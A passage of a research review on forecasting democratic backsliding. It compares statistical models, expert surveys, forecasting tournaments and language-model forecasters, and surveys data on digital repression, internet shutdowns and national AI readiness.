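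According to Machine Learning for Peace's *Civic Space*, the funding the project lost in February 2025 had come from the Defense Department's Minerva Research Initiative and the US Agency for International Development. The project's last six-month forecasts, from November 2024, ran into 2025, but it had stopped collecting the data needed to check them. Measuring their accuracy would require processing later news in the same way.

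### Do the models beat a record of past events?

Coups and attacks on courts often recur in the same countries. A simple baseline would use only a country's past events, such as the number of months since the last coup and the number of coups in the previous five years. Neither team has published a score for such a baseline, so we don't know how much news coverage improves the forecasts.

Vassallo breaks down one of the Barcelona model's forecasts with Shapley values, which divide a forecast among the variables that produced it. Of the eight variables named in the chart, four record past events or violence, three come from news text and one is income per person. Past events clearly matter, but a single forecast cannot show how much less accurate the model would be without the news variables.

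For attacks on the judiciary, the AUC-ROC falls from 0.78 to 0.68 in the hard cases, which suggests that much of the model's success comes from countries where such attacks had already happened. For coups it stays at 0.76, so the model can do more than list countries that have had one recently. That result could come from news, but also from income or V-Dem's indices.

Soltani and colleagues conclude that monthly civic data significantly improve forecasts, but for travel warnings they compare their model only with random guessing. They rank martial law, protests and censorship among the most useful variables, but the rankings do not show how much accuracy each variable adds. The censorship measure covers bans on websites and restrictions on journalists, so it comes close to measuring digital repression, but it does not separate online from offline censorship.

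Djuve has described a better design for monthly forecasts of regime breakdown. The project trains a baseline on a few predictors chosen from earlier research, then compares it with models built around particular themes. The same method would work for news. Researchers would train one model on past events, a second on past events and yearly indices, and a third on all of these plus news, then test all three on the same months.

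Such a test should also use events that people have identified from sources other than the news. The Barcelona team's system finds new events in the news and then uses the news to forecast them. An event that newspapers barely covered may be missing from both the predictors and the outcomes, and the model is then not penalised for failing to forecast it.

One alternative, the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset* (2025), contains 22,507 observations from 152 countries between 2000 and 2023, most dated to the month. It separates likely precursors of erosion, such as a president's verbal attack on judges, from symptoms, such as packing the court. Researchers could therefore test whether the precursors come first. But the events come from Freedom House's yearly reports and students' case studies, so the list is too slow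 for live warnings. It also grew from 5,985 events mainly because its coders began to include Freedom House reports, so a rise in the count does not necessarily mean more erosion.

The intergovernmental organisation International IDEA also publishes monthly reports of events that affect democracy. According to its *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026), staff sometimes add a report later and file it under the month when the event took place. A back-test that used those dates would give the model reports that had not been published at the time of the forecast, so researchers would also need to know when each report first appeared.

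## How well do experts, forecasting tournaments and language models predict backsliding?

A statistical model can only use information that someone has already turned into data. A person or a language model with access to the news can change a forecast the same day a report comes out that a president plans to ignore a court ruling. They can also answer narrower questions than the yearly statistical models do, such as whether the US government will charge a journalist under the Espionage Act by the end of 2028. But most of the available questions are about the United States, and a forecaster who does well on them may not be able to tell which of 169 countries will decline next.

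### Experts expect too much bad news

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has surveyed experts on American democracy since 2017, and in several surveys has asked them how likely particular events are. With Andrew Little, one of the two scholars who argued that expert scores exaggerate democratic decline, it compared the forecasts from four past surveys with what happened. The surveys covered 82 events. The researchers judged 73 of them clearly bad for democracy, such as a disputed election leading to violence that kills more than ten people, and 69 of these had a known outcome. Each event had 254 expert forecasts on average.

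The experts gave these 69 events an average probability of 45 percent, but only 15 of them (22 percent) happened. The gap was widest in October 2024, when the average forecast was 44 percent and 11 percent of the events happened.

A single expert's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20. Bright Line Watch compares this with 0.25, the score for answering 50 percent every time, but that baseline is easy to beat. Giving every event a probability of 22 percent, the base rate, would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.17, which is better than the typical expert. Nobody could have known the exact rate in advance, but even guessing 30 percent for every event would have scored 0.18.

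The researchers improved the forecasts in two ways. They took the median forecast for each event, which cancels out some individual errors, and they corrected for pessimism. The correction has three steps:

1. Pair the median forecast for each past event with its outcome, 1 or 0.
2. Fit a smooth curve that estimates how often events with a given median forecast happened.
3. Replace each forecast with the value of the curve at that point.

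The correction curve hardly changes very high forecasts but sharply lowers middling ones. In November 2024 the median expert gave a 70 percent chance that Donald Trump would create a board to review generals and recommend removing them, and the curve lowered this to 41 percent. It lowered the chance that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian, the official who interprets its rules, from 50 to 14 percent.

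| Forecast for the 69 events | Brier score | Improvement on always saying 22 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 0.25 | −46 percent |
| Single expert | 0.20 | −17 percent |
| Single expert, corrected | 0.14 | 18 percent |
| Median expert | 0.17 | About zero |
| Median expert, corrected | 0.10 | 42 percent |

The researchers fitted the curve to the same 69 events they used to score it, and they report no test on other events. The correction would therefore probably do somewhat worse than 0.10 on new events.

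The shape of the curve is probably a smaller problem than changes in the size of the experts' error. A much cruder correction does almost as well as the curve. The experts' forecasts were 23 points too high on average, and subtracting 23 points from each would have lowered a single expert's Brier score by the square of that error, 0.053, from 0.20 to about 0.15. The curve lowered it to 0.14. But the error was 33 points in October 2024, and all 69 events come from surveys before Trump's second term. If a government starts doing more of what the experts fear, a correction based on earlier years will make their forecasts too low.

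Even without any correction, the experts as a group were good at ranking events by likelihood. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50 percent happened, the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter. Of the 16 events with a median above 75 percent, 13 happened. Only one of the 13 events in between happened, so an event with a median forecast of 60 percent was unlikely to happen.

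Pessimism also varied between experts. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate, but they still overestimated the risk of bad events by almost 20 points. People from outside political science and the quarter of experts who rated American democracy lowest did little better than if they had always answered 50 percent. These results somewhat support the argument that pessimism affects democracy scores, but they do not show that pessimism has grown over time, because the questions changed between surveys.

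Experts can forecast about as accurately as people with a proven forecasting record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks such as pandemics, AI and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and top forecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions with known answers.

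### The Good Judgment Project and the "80 percent" claim

Forecasting tournaments look for people who forecast well regardless of their field. The best known is the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. According to a talk by Schrodt (2017), *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict*, the project evaluated about 2,000 forecasts on political and economic subjects, usually six to twelve months ahead. About 90 percent of the forecasters did no better than chance. A small group, whom the project called superforecasters, were "80% to 85% accurate" year after year, and did even better in teams. Prior expertise in a subject improved accuracy by only 2 percent.

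Schrodt's figures combine all the subjects, with no separate result for coups, the fall of governments or democratic decline. They are good evidence that some people forecast political events consistently well. It is unclear whether the same people can forecast backsliding, because it is rarer and slower than most tournament events.

Schrodt also says the superforecasters were about as accurate as the Political Instability Task Force's model, at roughly 80 percent. But the two figures measure different things, because the Task Force's is an AUC-ROC, which depends only on how well the model ranks countries.

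The talk does not define the superforecasters' figure of 80 to 85 percent, which may be the share of questions on which their favoured answer was right. On Metaculus, a large forecasting website, about 70 percent of yes-or-no questions end in "no", so 80 percent would be a real improvement on always answering "no". Instability begins in fewer than 2 percent of country-years, so 80 percent would be much worse than always answering "no" when forecasting it.

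The forecasts also cover different periods and cases. The Task Force looked two years ahead and included many plainly stable countries, which are easy to rank. Tournament organisers tend to choose questions with uncertain answers. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to ask superforecasters to estimate the risk in each of the Task Force's countries and score both sets of forecasts against the same outcomes.

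### Language models on political questions

Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions about events in the second half of 2024. All the models had finished training before the questions opened. Each received summaries of recent news and answered every question five times. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 overall and 0.120 on politics and governance.

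The political questions included when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate and whether either candidate's approval would be above a certain level by September. A model can do well on such questions by following the news and the polls, but that helps little in predicting whether a government will weaken its courts. Lu also found that the models did significantly worse than experienced forecasters whom Metaculus had paid to take part.

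The test closest to backsliding is probably in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), by Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems. AI agents read news articles, wrote 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and later looked up the answers. People checked 100 of the questions and found that the agents had settled about 4 percent of them wrongly. More than a fifth of the questions were about regulation and policy, and many others were about the US government, court cases or diplomacy, but only 29 were about elections.

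Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. Because 29 percent of the questions ended in "yes", a forecaster who always said 29 percent would have scored about 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro's score was 35 percent better than this baseline, and GPT-5's was 28 percent better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, uses the same kind of baseline. The FutureSearch test had no human forecasters, so it does not show how the models compare with people.

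The main comparison of language models with people comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081.

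By July 2026, the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Such systems are often more than a single model. Cassi's, for example, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning.

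Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the company that grew out of the tournament project, raises three objections. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on later questions. They worked mostly alone, although the project's research found that teams do better. And the systems may have copied the prediction markets, since the benchmark shows forecasters the current market price.

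There is good evidence for the third objection. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price by more than chance would explain, and neither had the superforecasters. A high score on the market questions therefore shows that a system is about as good as the market, which it can achieve by copying the price. This matters for backsliding because few countries have an active market on what will happen to their courts or elections.

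Metaculus runs tournaments that prevent this kind of copying. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes one held from January to April 2026, in which a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions against a team of the ten best AI systems. The organisers kept the professionals' forecasts hidden until the end. They then compared the probabilities that the two teams had given to what happened:

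Score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. The AI team's average score was −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which corresponds to giving the correct outcome a 49 percent probability when the professionals gave it 60 percent. In the spring of 2026 its average was −1.25, which corresponds to 59 percent against 60, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. AI systems are thus about as good as professionals on short-term questions across many subjects, including politics and elections. All of these questions had answers within about five months, whereas V-Dem's models forecast two years ahead and an episode of backsliding can last a decade.

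Back-tests could in principle fill this gap, but they are hard to run fairly on language models. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on past questions, scoring 0.108 against their 0.111. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, treats this and similar results as inconclusive because an online search can return pages written after the event. The system's developers found such leaks in 1.65 percent of their search results.

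The problem is worse for backsliding, since the training data of a 2025 model includes a great deal about what Viktor Orbán did to Hungary after 2010. Asking the model to forecast from 2009 would test its recall of that data. A fair test can only use events that took place after the model's training ended, and about seven adverse regime transitions occur every two years.

### The US Democracy Threat Index

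In December 2025, Bright Line Watch and Metaculus launched the US Democracy Threat Index, a live forecasting test that includes people and AI systems but covers only the United States. According to Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), Bright Line Watch chose 39 events in six areas, from electoral integrity to the rule of law, to match the democratic principles in its expert surveys. Forecasters estimate the chance that each event will happen in 2025–26 and in 2027–28, and the most accurate share $10,000 in prizes. Metaculus also worked out which of the events had happened in 2021–22 and 2023–24.

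For each question, Metaculus takes the median forecast and gives recent forecasts more weight. The index is the plain average of the results:

Index = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ

Here N is the number of questions and pᵢ is the probability for question i. The index weights every event equally, so a losing presidential candidate refusing to concede counts as much as a president's net worth quadrupling.

The Democracy Threat Index still had 39 questions in August 2026, according to Bright Line Watch. Metaculus lists 40, probably because it includes a separate question about expert ratings. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* gives the number as 153, probably because it counts each question once for each of the four two-year periods, which would give at most 156.

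Astral Codex Ten praises the index for being open and for measuring the chance of serious events before they happen, but raises two main concerns. The first is bias in the choice of questions. One question is about government contracts for companies that have invested in a cryptocurrency linked to the president, a form of influence so far associated with Republicans. Even honest question writers may find it easier to think of one party's abuses. The same problem makes the scores for 2021–24 hard to interpret, because the writers chose the questions in 2025, when some threats were new, and a lower score for 2021–22 may only mean that they had later events in mind. The second concern is that a group of partisans could join the site and push the forecasts up. A median resists this better than an average, but Astral Codex Ten would like prediction markets to carry some of the same questions as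 a check.

Readers of the Metaculus announcement also objected to the choice of questions. One called them a list of things that left-wing academics expected the Trump administration to do. Metaculus replied that in Trump's first term the experts had rated democracy higher than the public did, and that the project would test their forecasts against what happened.

The index also changes as time passes, because the chance that an event will still happen by a fixed date falls as the date approaches. An event with a 33 percent chance over the next year has only about a 10 percent chance once 100 days are left, if the daily risk stays the same. After adjusting for this, Bright Line Watch found that most forecasts for 2025–26 were fairly stable between January and August 2026. The index for 2027–28 is a better guide to changes in opinion because that period has not begun. It fell from 47 percent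 in late 2025 to 39 percent in early 2026.

### How the forecasts have done so far

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 events that still counted for 2025–26 had happened by August 2026. (Metaculus withdrew one question because of faulty wording and relaunched another.) Four of the 11 happened before the launch. The other seven included the five events that forecasters had rated most likely, which is encouraging.

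It is too early to calculate a fair score. A question can resolve "yes" at any time but usually cannot resolve "no" until the period closes on 31 December 2026. All the questions settled so far have therefore resolved "yes", and a forecaster who gave every question a 100 percent chance would have a perfect Brier score on them.

Forecasters had given the other two events probabilities of only 13 and 7 percent. One was a government contract worth over $100 million for GEO Group, which had given $1 million to a political group linked to Trump. The other was a congressional campaign by Nancy Lacore, a former head of the Navy Reserve, who filed as a candidate less than six months after leaving active duty. Both events had already happened while the forecasts were still low, so the forecasters had missed them.

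Two AI systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, did find and cite the evidence. Each gave both events at least a 92 percent chance, and Metaculus then settled the questions as "yes". A third, Mantic, gave them 31 and 24 percent. But Preseen and FutureSearch also made claims that did not hold up. Preseen, for example, gave a 98 percent chance that a state had lost its law against lawsuits designed to silence critics, and Bright Line Watch did not think the evidence was strong enough to settle the question. AI systems seem better than the crowd at searching for past events that might qualify, but less reliable at judging whether they do.

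The typical AI forecast and the crowd's forecast have a correlation of 0.88 for 2027–28, a period with no past events to find, compared with 0.30 for 2025–26. This agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, since both may rely on the same news.

In July 2026 Bright Line Watch also put six of the questions to its experts, so experts, the Metaculus crowd and three AI systems have all forecast the same events, though up to eight weeks apart. The table shows the experts' forecasts after the correction for pessimism. The last column shows their uncorrected estimate of how likely an attempt is to have a harmful result if someone makes one.

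| Event | Period | Chance that it happens | Chance of a harmful result if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure | 2027–28 | 46–61 percent | 79 percent (charges) |
| Order not to enforce a court ruling | 2027–28 | Crowd 45 percent, others 11–24 | 43 percent |
| Espionage Act charges against a journalist | 2027–28 | 13–30 percent | 54 percent |
| Two or more losing candidates refuse to concede | 2025–26 | Experts 14 percent, crowd 17, AI 26–42 | 27 percent |
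| Suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court | 2027–28 | 4–11 percent | 60 percent |
| Removal of a nominee from the ballot | 2025–26 | 2–5 percent | 74 percent |

The last column matters because the index counts attempts, and a forecaster could predict every attempt correctly and still be wrong about whether democracy weakens. The experts thought charges were very likely if the government investigated a leading opponent, but put the chance of a conviction by 2030 at only 7 percent.

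None of the six questions had been resolved when Bright Line Watch published the forecasts. The two on the 2026 elections will be settled first, and the other four run to the end of 2028. No tournament has yet published scores for people and AI systems on the same set of backsliding events. The 2025–26 questions should provide the first such scores in early 2027, but they cover only two or three dozen events in one country, many of them connected, which is not enough to distinguish between forecasters of similar skill. The index also doesn't include a statistical model like V-Dem's.

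The closest thing to a settled comparison uses experts' own rating of American democracy, on a scale from 0 to 100. According to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), the Metaculus crowd expected a rating of 50 at the end of 2025, and Mantic expected 52. The experts who answered before the US raid on Venezuela on 3 January 2026 gave 60, and those who answered after it gave 56. Both forecasts were too pessimistic, and Mantic's was slightly closer, but one question is very little evidence. On a similar Metaculus question about an established index, *What will be the Economist Democracy Index for the United States* (2025), 94 forecasters gave an estimate of 7.37 for 2026, with the answer due in March 2027.

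### Questions about AI and digital repression

The tournaments have included few questions about technology and democracy. None of the questions that Bright Line Watch lists for its index, or spells out in its July 2026 report, concerns AI, online censorship or digital surveillance. The Metaculus tournament for AI systems included questions about AI, but the published examples are about companies, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public.

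Bright Line Watch's experts regard digital repression as a danger. In early 2026 the group asked them about subpoenas that the Department of Homeland Security had sent to technology companies for personal information about users whose accounts tracked or criticised the department. Of the experts, 95 percent called this a threat to democracy, and 86 percent a serious or extraordinary one. But they were rating something that had already happened, and nobody had asked them beforehand how likely it was.

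A forecasting question about such subpoenas would be easy to write and would test whether people and AI systems can foresee digital repression in the United States. But to find out whether digital repression helps predict democratic decline, researchers need the same measurements for many countries over many years.

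## What data exist on digital repression and national AI capacity?

The Digital Society Project, a yearly expert survey about politics on the internet, comes closest to meeting this need. It uses V-Dem's country experts and its statistical model for combining their answers. The latest release, Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues' *Digital Society Project Dataset v8* (2026), covers 179 countries from 2000 to 2025. Other organisations score internet freedom, count internet shutdowns or rate how ready countries are to use AI, but most of their data cover fewer countries, fewer years or both.

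### The Digital Society Project and the Digital Repression Index

The project has 35 indicators in five areas: false information on social media, freedom of digital media, internet regulation, polarisation of online media, and social divisions. For each indicator, the experts answer a question on a short scale. On internet filtering, for example, they answer 0 if the government regularly removes political content that does not support it, and 4 if it never or almost never does.

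Only some of the 35 indicators concern repression. Others cover how much candidates use social media in campaigns, whether the law protects people from online hate speech, and how polarised society is. None is specifically about AI. A researcher who adds all 35 to a forecasting model is therefore testing whether data on digital politics in general improve its forecasts.

In the *Digital Society Survey Codebook*, Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues (2026) recommend using scores based on at least five experts and strongly advise against using those based on three or fewer. Experts are scarcest in countries with small populations. Scores for past years change slightly from one release to the next, as V-Dem's democracy scores do. New scores come out about three months after the year they describe.

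Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, condenses 12 of the indicators into two scores for each country and year. Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, from January 2026, covers 2004 to 2024. The first score measures digital repression itself and combines eight indicators:

- internet filtering
- internet shutdowns
- social media shutdowns
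- censorship of social media posts
- monitoring of social media
- arrests for political content online
- false information spread at home by the government
- false information spread at home by major parties

The other score measures the capacity for repression. It combines a government's ability to filter the internet, shut it down, regulate online content and defend itself against cyberattacks.

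Feldstein builds both scores with factor analysis, which estimates a single hidden dimension behind indicators that rise and fall together and gives more weight to the indicators that follow it closely. Some indicators are only loosely related to what their score is meant to measure. One covers false information spread by major parties, including those in opposition, so a country can score higher on repression because its opposition lies online. Another covers skill at stopping cyberattacks, which is different from skill at censoring citizens.

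The repression score does not measure how advanced a country's technology is. Feldstein's slides *Measuring Digital Repression* (2023) list Eritrea and South Sudan, where few people are online, among the most digitally repressive countries in 2022, alongside China and Iran.

### Freedom on the Net

Freedom House publishes a yearly report on internet freedom, *Freedom on the Net*, which does not depend on V-Dem's experts. *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* sets out 21 questions worth up to 100 points, with 25 for obstacles to access, 35 for limits on content and 40 for violations of users' rights. A country with at least 70 points is "Free", and one with fewer than 40 is "Not Free".

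The total score measures more than repression. Nine points depend on the quality, price and reach of internet connections, which mostly reflect a country's wealth. Another six depend partly on judicial independence, which is also a standard covariate in forecasts of democratic decline.

Two recent changes make the series harder to use. Until 2024, outside researchers drafted each country's scores and then reviewed them together at regional meetings. Since 2025, because of budget constraints, Freedom House staff have done the scoring, and independent experts have checked the results for most countries. A change in a country's score between the 2024 and 2025 editions may therefore be due partly to the change of scorers. The 2026 edition, Vesteinsson's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, describes June 2025 to May 2026 and covers only 38 countries, because Freedom House had paused its work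 on 34 others.

### Counting internet shutdowns

Experts rate a whole year at a time, but shutdowns can be recorded individually, by date and place. The digital rights organisation Access Now has recorded them since 2016 with a coalition of other groups. It defines a shutdown as a deliberate disruption that makes the internet or electronic communications unusable for a particular population or place, and it counts only disruptions that last more than an hour. Blocking a messaging or social media platform counts, but blocking a news website doesn't.

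In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) count 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest annual total so far. Access Now's full list, available through its *#KeepItOn Data Dashboard*, contains 2,102 shutdowns.

A country's shutdown count depends heavily on the counting rules. Access Now treats each decision by the authorities as one shutdown, so ten snap decisions during a wave of protests count as ten, while a single announced policy of shutdowns for an exam season counts as one. A platform block that lasts for years counts once in each year.

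The number also depends on how much outsiders can find out. India had 65 recorded shutdowns in 2025, and its totals are high partly because court orders require the authorities to publish their shutdown decisions. Myanmar had 95, but its military has probably carried out hundreds of undocumented local shutdowns. China had only two. Its government has less need to cut people off because its censorship and surveillance are so extensive, and activists there face great danger if they report a shutdown.

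Many shutdowns have little to do with a government weakening its own democracy. Rosson and Anthonio link 125 of the 2025 shutdowns to armed conflict, and foreign governments or forces imposed 18. School exams are another common reason. *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), by the Internet Society, a non-profit that keeps a separate list, reports that shutdowns to prevent cheating rose from 17 in 2019 to 85 in 2024, then fell to 59 in 2025. A forecaster would do better to count only shutdowns linked to protests, elections or political crises.

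The Internet Society's web page *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* gives a total of 916 shutdowns for those seven years. Access Now counts almost as many, 906, for 2023 to 2025 alone.

Both organisations also revise their older figures. TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* (2025) reported Access Now's total for 2024 as 296, but the total is now 304. The Internet Society audited its whole list in 2026 and found that older shutdowns were harder to confirm, partly because some measurement data from before 2022 are no longer available. Part of any long-term rise in recorded shutdowns may therefore come from better monitoring.

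### Trade in surveillance AI and general AI readiness

Data on AI itself are scarcer. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tracked which countries export and import surveillance AI each year. They found that China is much more likely to export it than other countries are. Because the data are yearly, researchers can compare purchases with protests or changes in democracy scores.

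Import data do not show whether the police used a system against protesters, against ordinary criminals or hardly at all. They also understate the capacity of countries that make their own systems, including China. And they miss other surveillance technology, such as Pegasus, the spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments for breaking into phones.

Several organisations rate countries' general AI capacity. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, has published its Government AI Readiness Index since 2017, and the index now covers most of the world's governments. In 2019 the media company Tortoise launched its Global AI Index, which measures talent, research, infrastructure and investment. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index rates 174 countries on digital infrastructure, workers' skills, innovation and regulation, using data for 2023.

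These indices measure how well a country could use AI for public services or economic growth. Rich countries with effective governments tend to score highest, so the scores correlate strongly with income. In a forecasting model that omits income, AI readiness may look like a useful predictor only because it stands in for income. Oxford Insights has also changed its method and its list of countries between editions, so a country's rank can change even if nothing in the country has.

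### A pilot index of vulnerability to AI

A pilot index published in 2026 tries to measure how vulnerable a country is to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse, which is closer to the forecasters' question. It covers 27 countries, which its developers chose for geographical and political variety. A higher score means less vulnerability. Scores run from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, and the top ten countries are all liberal democracies.

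The index combines 29 indicators about AI with 88 others about the general health of a country's democracy. The developers sort them into five "drivers": economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, the state's capacity to regulate AI, and polarisation. They put each indicator on a common scale:

Scaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

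Each driver's score combines its indicators, and the final score is the plain average of the five drivers. If a country has no data for an indicator, its score leaves that indicator out instead of counting it as a bad result. This is practical, but it may inflate the scores of governments that publish little.

The developers included the 88 general indicators so that the same level of AI capability would count as more dangerous in an authoritarian state than in a democracy. This is a drawback for forecasting because three-quarters of the indicators are not about AI. If the index did predict backsliding, the prediction might come entirely from information that other models already have.

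The developers found that the ranking was almost always robust to changes in how they scaled, weighted or filled in the data, but not to the type of average they used. A plain average lets a strong driver make up for a weak one, while a geometric average, which multiplies the five values and takes the fifth root, penalises imbalance. For example, a country that scores 90 on four drivers and 40 on the last has a plain average of 80 and a geometric average of about 76.5. It would rank above a country that scores 78 on all five under the plain average, but below it under the geometric one.

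| Country | Plain average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Four drivers at 90, one at 40 | 80 | 76.5 |
| All five drivers at 78 | 78 | 78 |

The first country is ahead on the plain average and behind on the geometric one. New Zealand, which has a relatively weak score for polarisation, ranks 10th of 27 with the plain average and 19th with the geometric one. Both averages are defensible, so choosing between them for forecasting requires testing which one predicts better.

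The developers have not reported testing the index against later events. A live test would need outcomes from 2027 onwards, and a back-test would require rebuilding the index for earlier years, when AI data were much sparser.

The table below compares the main sources, apart from the general readiness indices.

| Measure | What it records | Who codes it | Countries | Years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
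| Digital Society Project | 35 aspects of online politics | V-Dem's country experts | 179 | 2000–2025 | About three months |
| Digital Repression Index | Use of and capacity for digital repression | Feldstein, from the Digital Society Project's ratings | Drawn from the Digital Society Project | 2004–2024 | About a year |
| Freedom on the Net | Internet freedom, from 0 to 100 | Freedom House staff since 2025 | 38, down from 72 | Yearly, latest to May 2026 | A few months |
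| Access Now's list | Shutdowns longer than an hour | Staff and partner groups | Worldwide | 2016–2025 | About three months |
| Internet Society's list | Shutdowns, graded by strength of evidence | Staff and a partner group | Worldwide | 2019–2025 | Eight months for the audited data |
| Surveillance AI trade | Exports and imports | Beraja and colleagues | Exporters and importers | Single study from 2023 | Not a yearly series |
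| Pilot vulnerability index | 117 indicators in five groups | Its developers, from existing data | 27 | One edition, 2026 | Not yet a series |

### What a government could do and what it does

The Digital Society Project asks separately about what a government could do with technology (its capacity) and what it does (its use). One question is how much of the country's internet access the government could shut down, from none to almost all, and another is how often it does so. A high score means more capacity on the first question but fewer shutdowns on the second, so a researcher who averaged the two without reversing one would get a meaningless number.

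*Digital Authoritarianism*, a study of the project's data, finds that democracies have more capacity for digital repression than closed regimes but generally hold back from using it, except under illiberal leaders. A model that treated capacity alone as a warning sign would therefore rank some of the safest democracies as high risks.

Bangladesh shows that a country can use internet shutdowns less while keeping much of its capacity to impose them. Sheikh Hasina's government routinely cut internet connections during protests and opposition rallies until a mass uprising removed it in August 2024. Vesteinsson reports that the country then had its first year without a shutdown since 2016. The interim government reportedly banned shutdowns in December 2025, although nobody has published the final text of the law. The ban does not remove officials' technical ability to cut connections, and a later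 government could repeal it. Other forms of repression have continued, and by May 2026 more than 280 journalists, some at online outlets, faced politicised charges.

In Kyrgyzstan, the state's capacity for digital repression grew before its use did. In July 2025 the authorities nationalised the telecommunications company ElKat, and President Sadyr Japarov then ordered every internet provider in the country to send its international traffic through it. This gave the state a single point from which to monitor or block that traffic. Rosson and Anthonio record only one shutdown in Kyrgyzstan that year, so a count of shutdowns would barely reflect the change. The monopoly was supposed to last one year from August 2025, but at the end of that year the authorities proposed extending it.

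A forecaster might want to use both measures. Capacity can exist before a leader decides to use it, so it could give an earlier warning, but only in combination with some sign that the leader might use it. *Factors that influence a country to exercise its capacity for digital repression* (Clarke and Johnson, 2026) examines what leads governments to do so. Feldstein argues in a piece for the United States Institute of Peace that digital tools can transform political control in states that already have extensive repression and strong security agencies, such as China and Russia. If he is right, the effect of a technology variable depends on the strength of those agencies, and a model that gives the variable the same weight everywhere will not capture this.

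Capacity is also harder for outsiders to judge. Citizens notice an internet shutdown, but few political scientists know exactly how many connections a ministry could cut. According to the Digital Society Project's *The Project*, the US National Science Foundation has approved funding to recruit more experts and collect better technical data, particularly on cybersecurity.

### Why the data are hard to use for forecasting

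The data series are short. V-Dem's forecasters trained their model of adverse regime transitions on data from 1970, but the Digital Society Project's data begin in 2000. Episodes of autocratization are rare, so 26 years of data contain few cases for estimating how much a technology variable improves forecasts.

Ratings made at the time cover an even shorter period. The Digital Society Project (2019) released its first dataset in April of that year, so the experts rated 2000 to 2018 in hindsight. A strict back-test could therefore start no earlier than the two-year forecast for 2019–2020. Only six two-year forecast periods had finished by the end of 2025, and they overlap. At the long-run base rate, the seven years from 2019 to 2025 would contain about 24 adverse regime transitions.

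Some of the datasets also cover too few countries. At a base rate of 4 percent over two years, the 38 countries in Freedom on the Net would have one or two adverse regime transitions, and the 27 in the pilot index would have about one. Researchers chose both groups for variety, so the results may not apply to other countries.

Many technology variables change slowly within a country because networks, regulators and trained staff take years to build. Like income, these variables may help identify vulnerable countries but not when a decline will start. A flexible model can also use a nearly constant score as a label for the country. It then appears to have learned something about technology when it has only learned which countries had trouble before.

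A country's internet freedom score may barely change even when its democracy declines sharply. The United States lost three points out of 100 in Freedom on the Net's 2025 edition and none in 2026, although its Electoral Democracy Index fell sharply in 2025. The two measures do not cover exactly the same periods.

The most serious problem is that V-Dem's network of experts provides both the Digital Society Project's ratings and V-Dem's democracy scores. An expert who is gloomy about a country may mark it down on both surveys, and the two sets of scores will then move together even if technology has no effect on democracy. If the errors in the ratings are unrelated to the true levels, the correlation between the scores is:

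Correlation = (covariance of true levels + covariance of rating errors) ÷ (SD of technology scores × SD of democracy scores)

Suppose the true levels behind two V-Dem scores are unrelated, but the experts' shared pessimism accounts for 20 percent of the variance in each score. The scores would still have a correlation of 0.2, entirely because of that pessimism. V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for experts who are consistently strict, but it cannot easily remove a change of mood that most of a country's experts share.

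Growing pessimism among experts harms a forecast most. If experts become gloomier over several years, they may lower their ratings of internet freedom in one year and their ratings of elections or courts in the next. The technology variable would then seem to predict a decline that partly reflects the experts' pessimism. Feldstein's index has the same problem, because all 12 of its indicators come from the Digital Society Project.

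The two surveys also overlap for a legitimate reason. If a government blocks opposition news sites, it restricts both internet freedom and freedom of expression, which is part of the Electoral Democracy Index. A model that uses such blocking to forecast a fall in that index is therefore partly predicting the rest of an event from its beginning.

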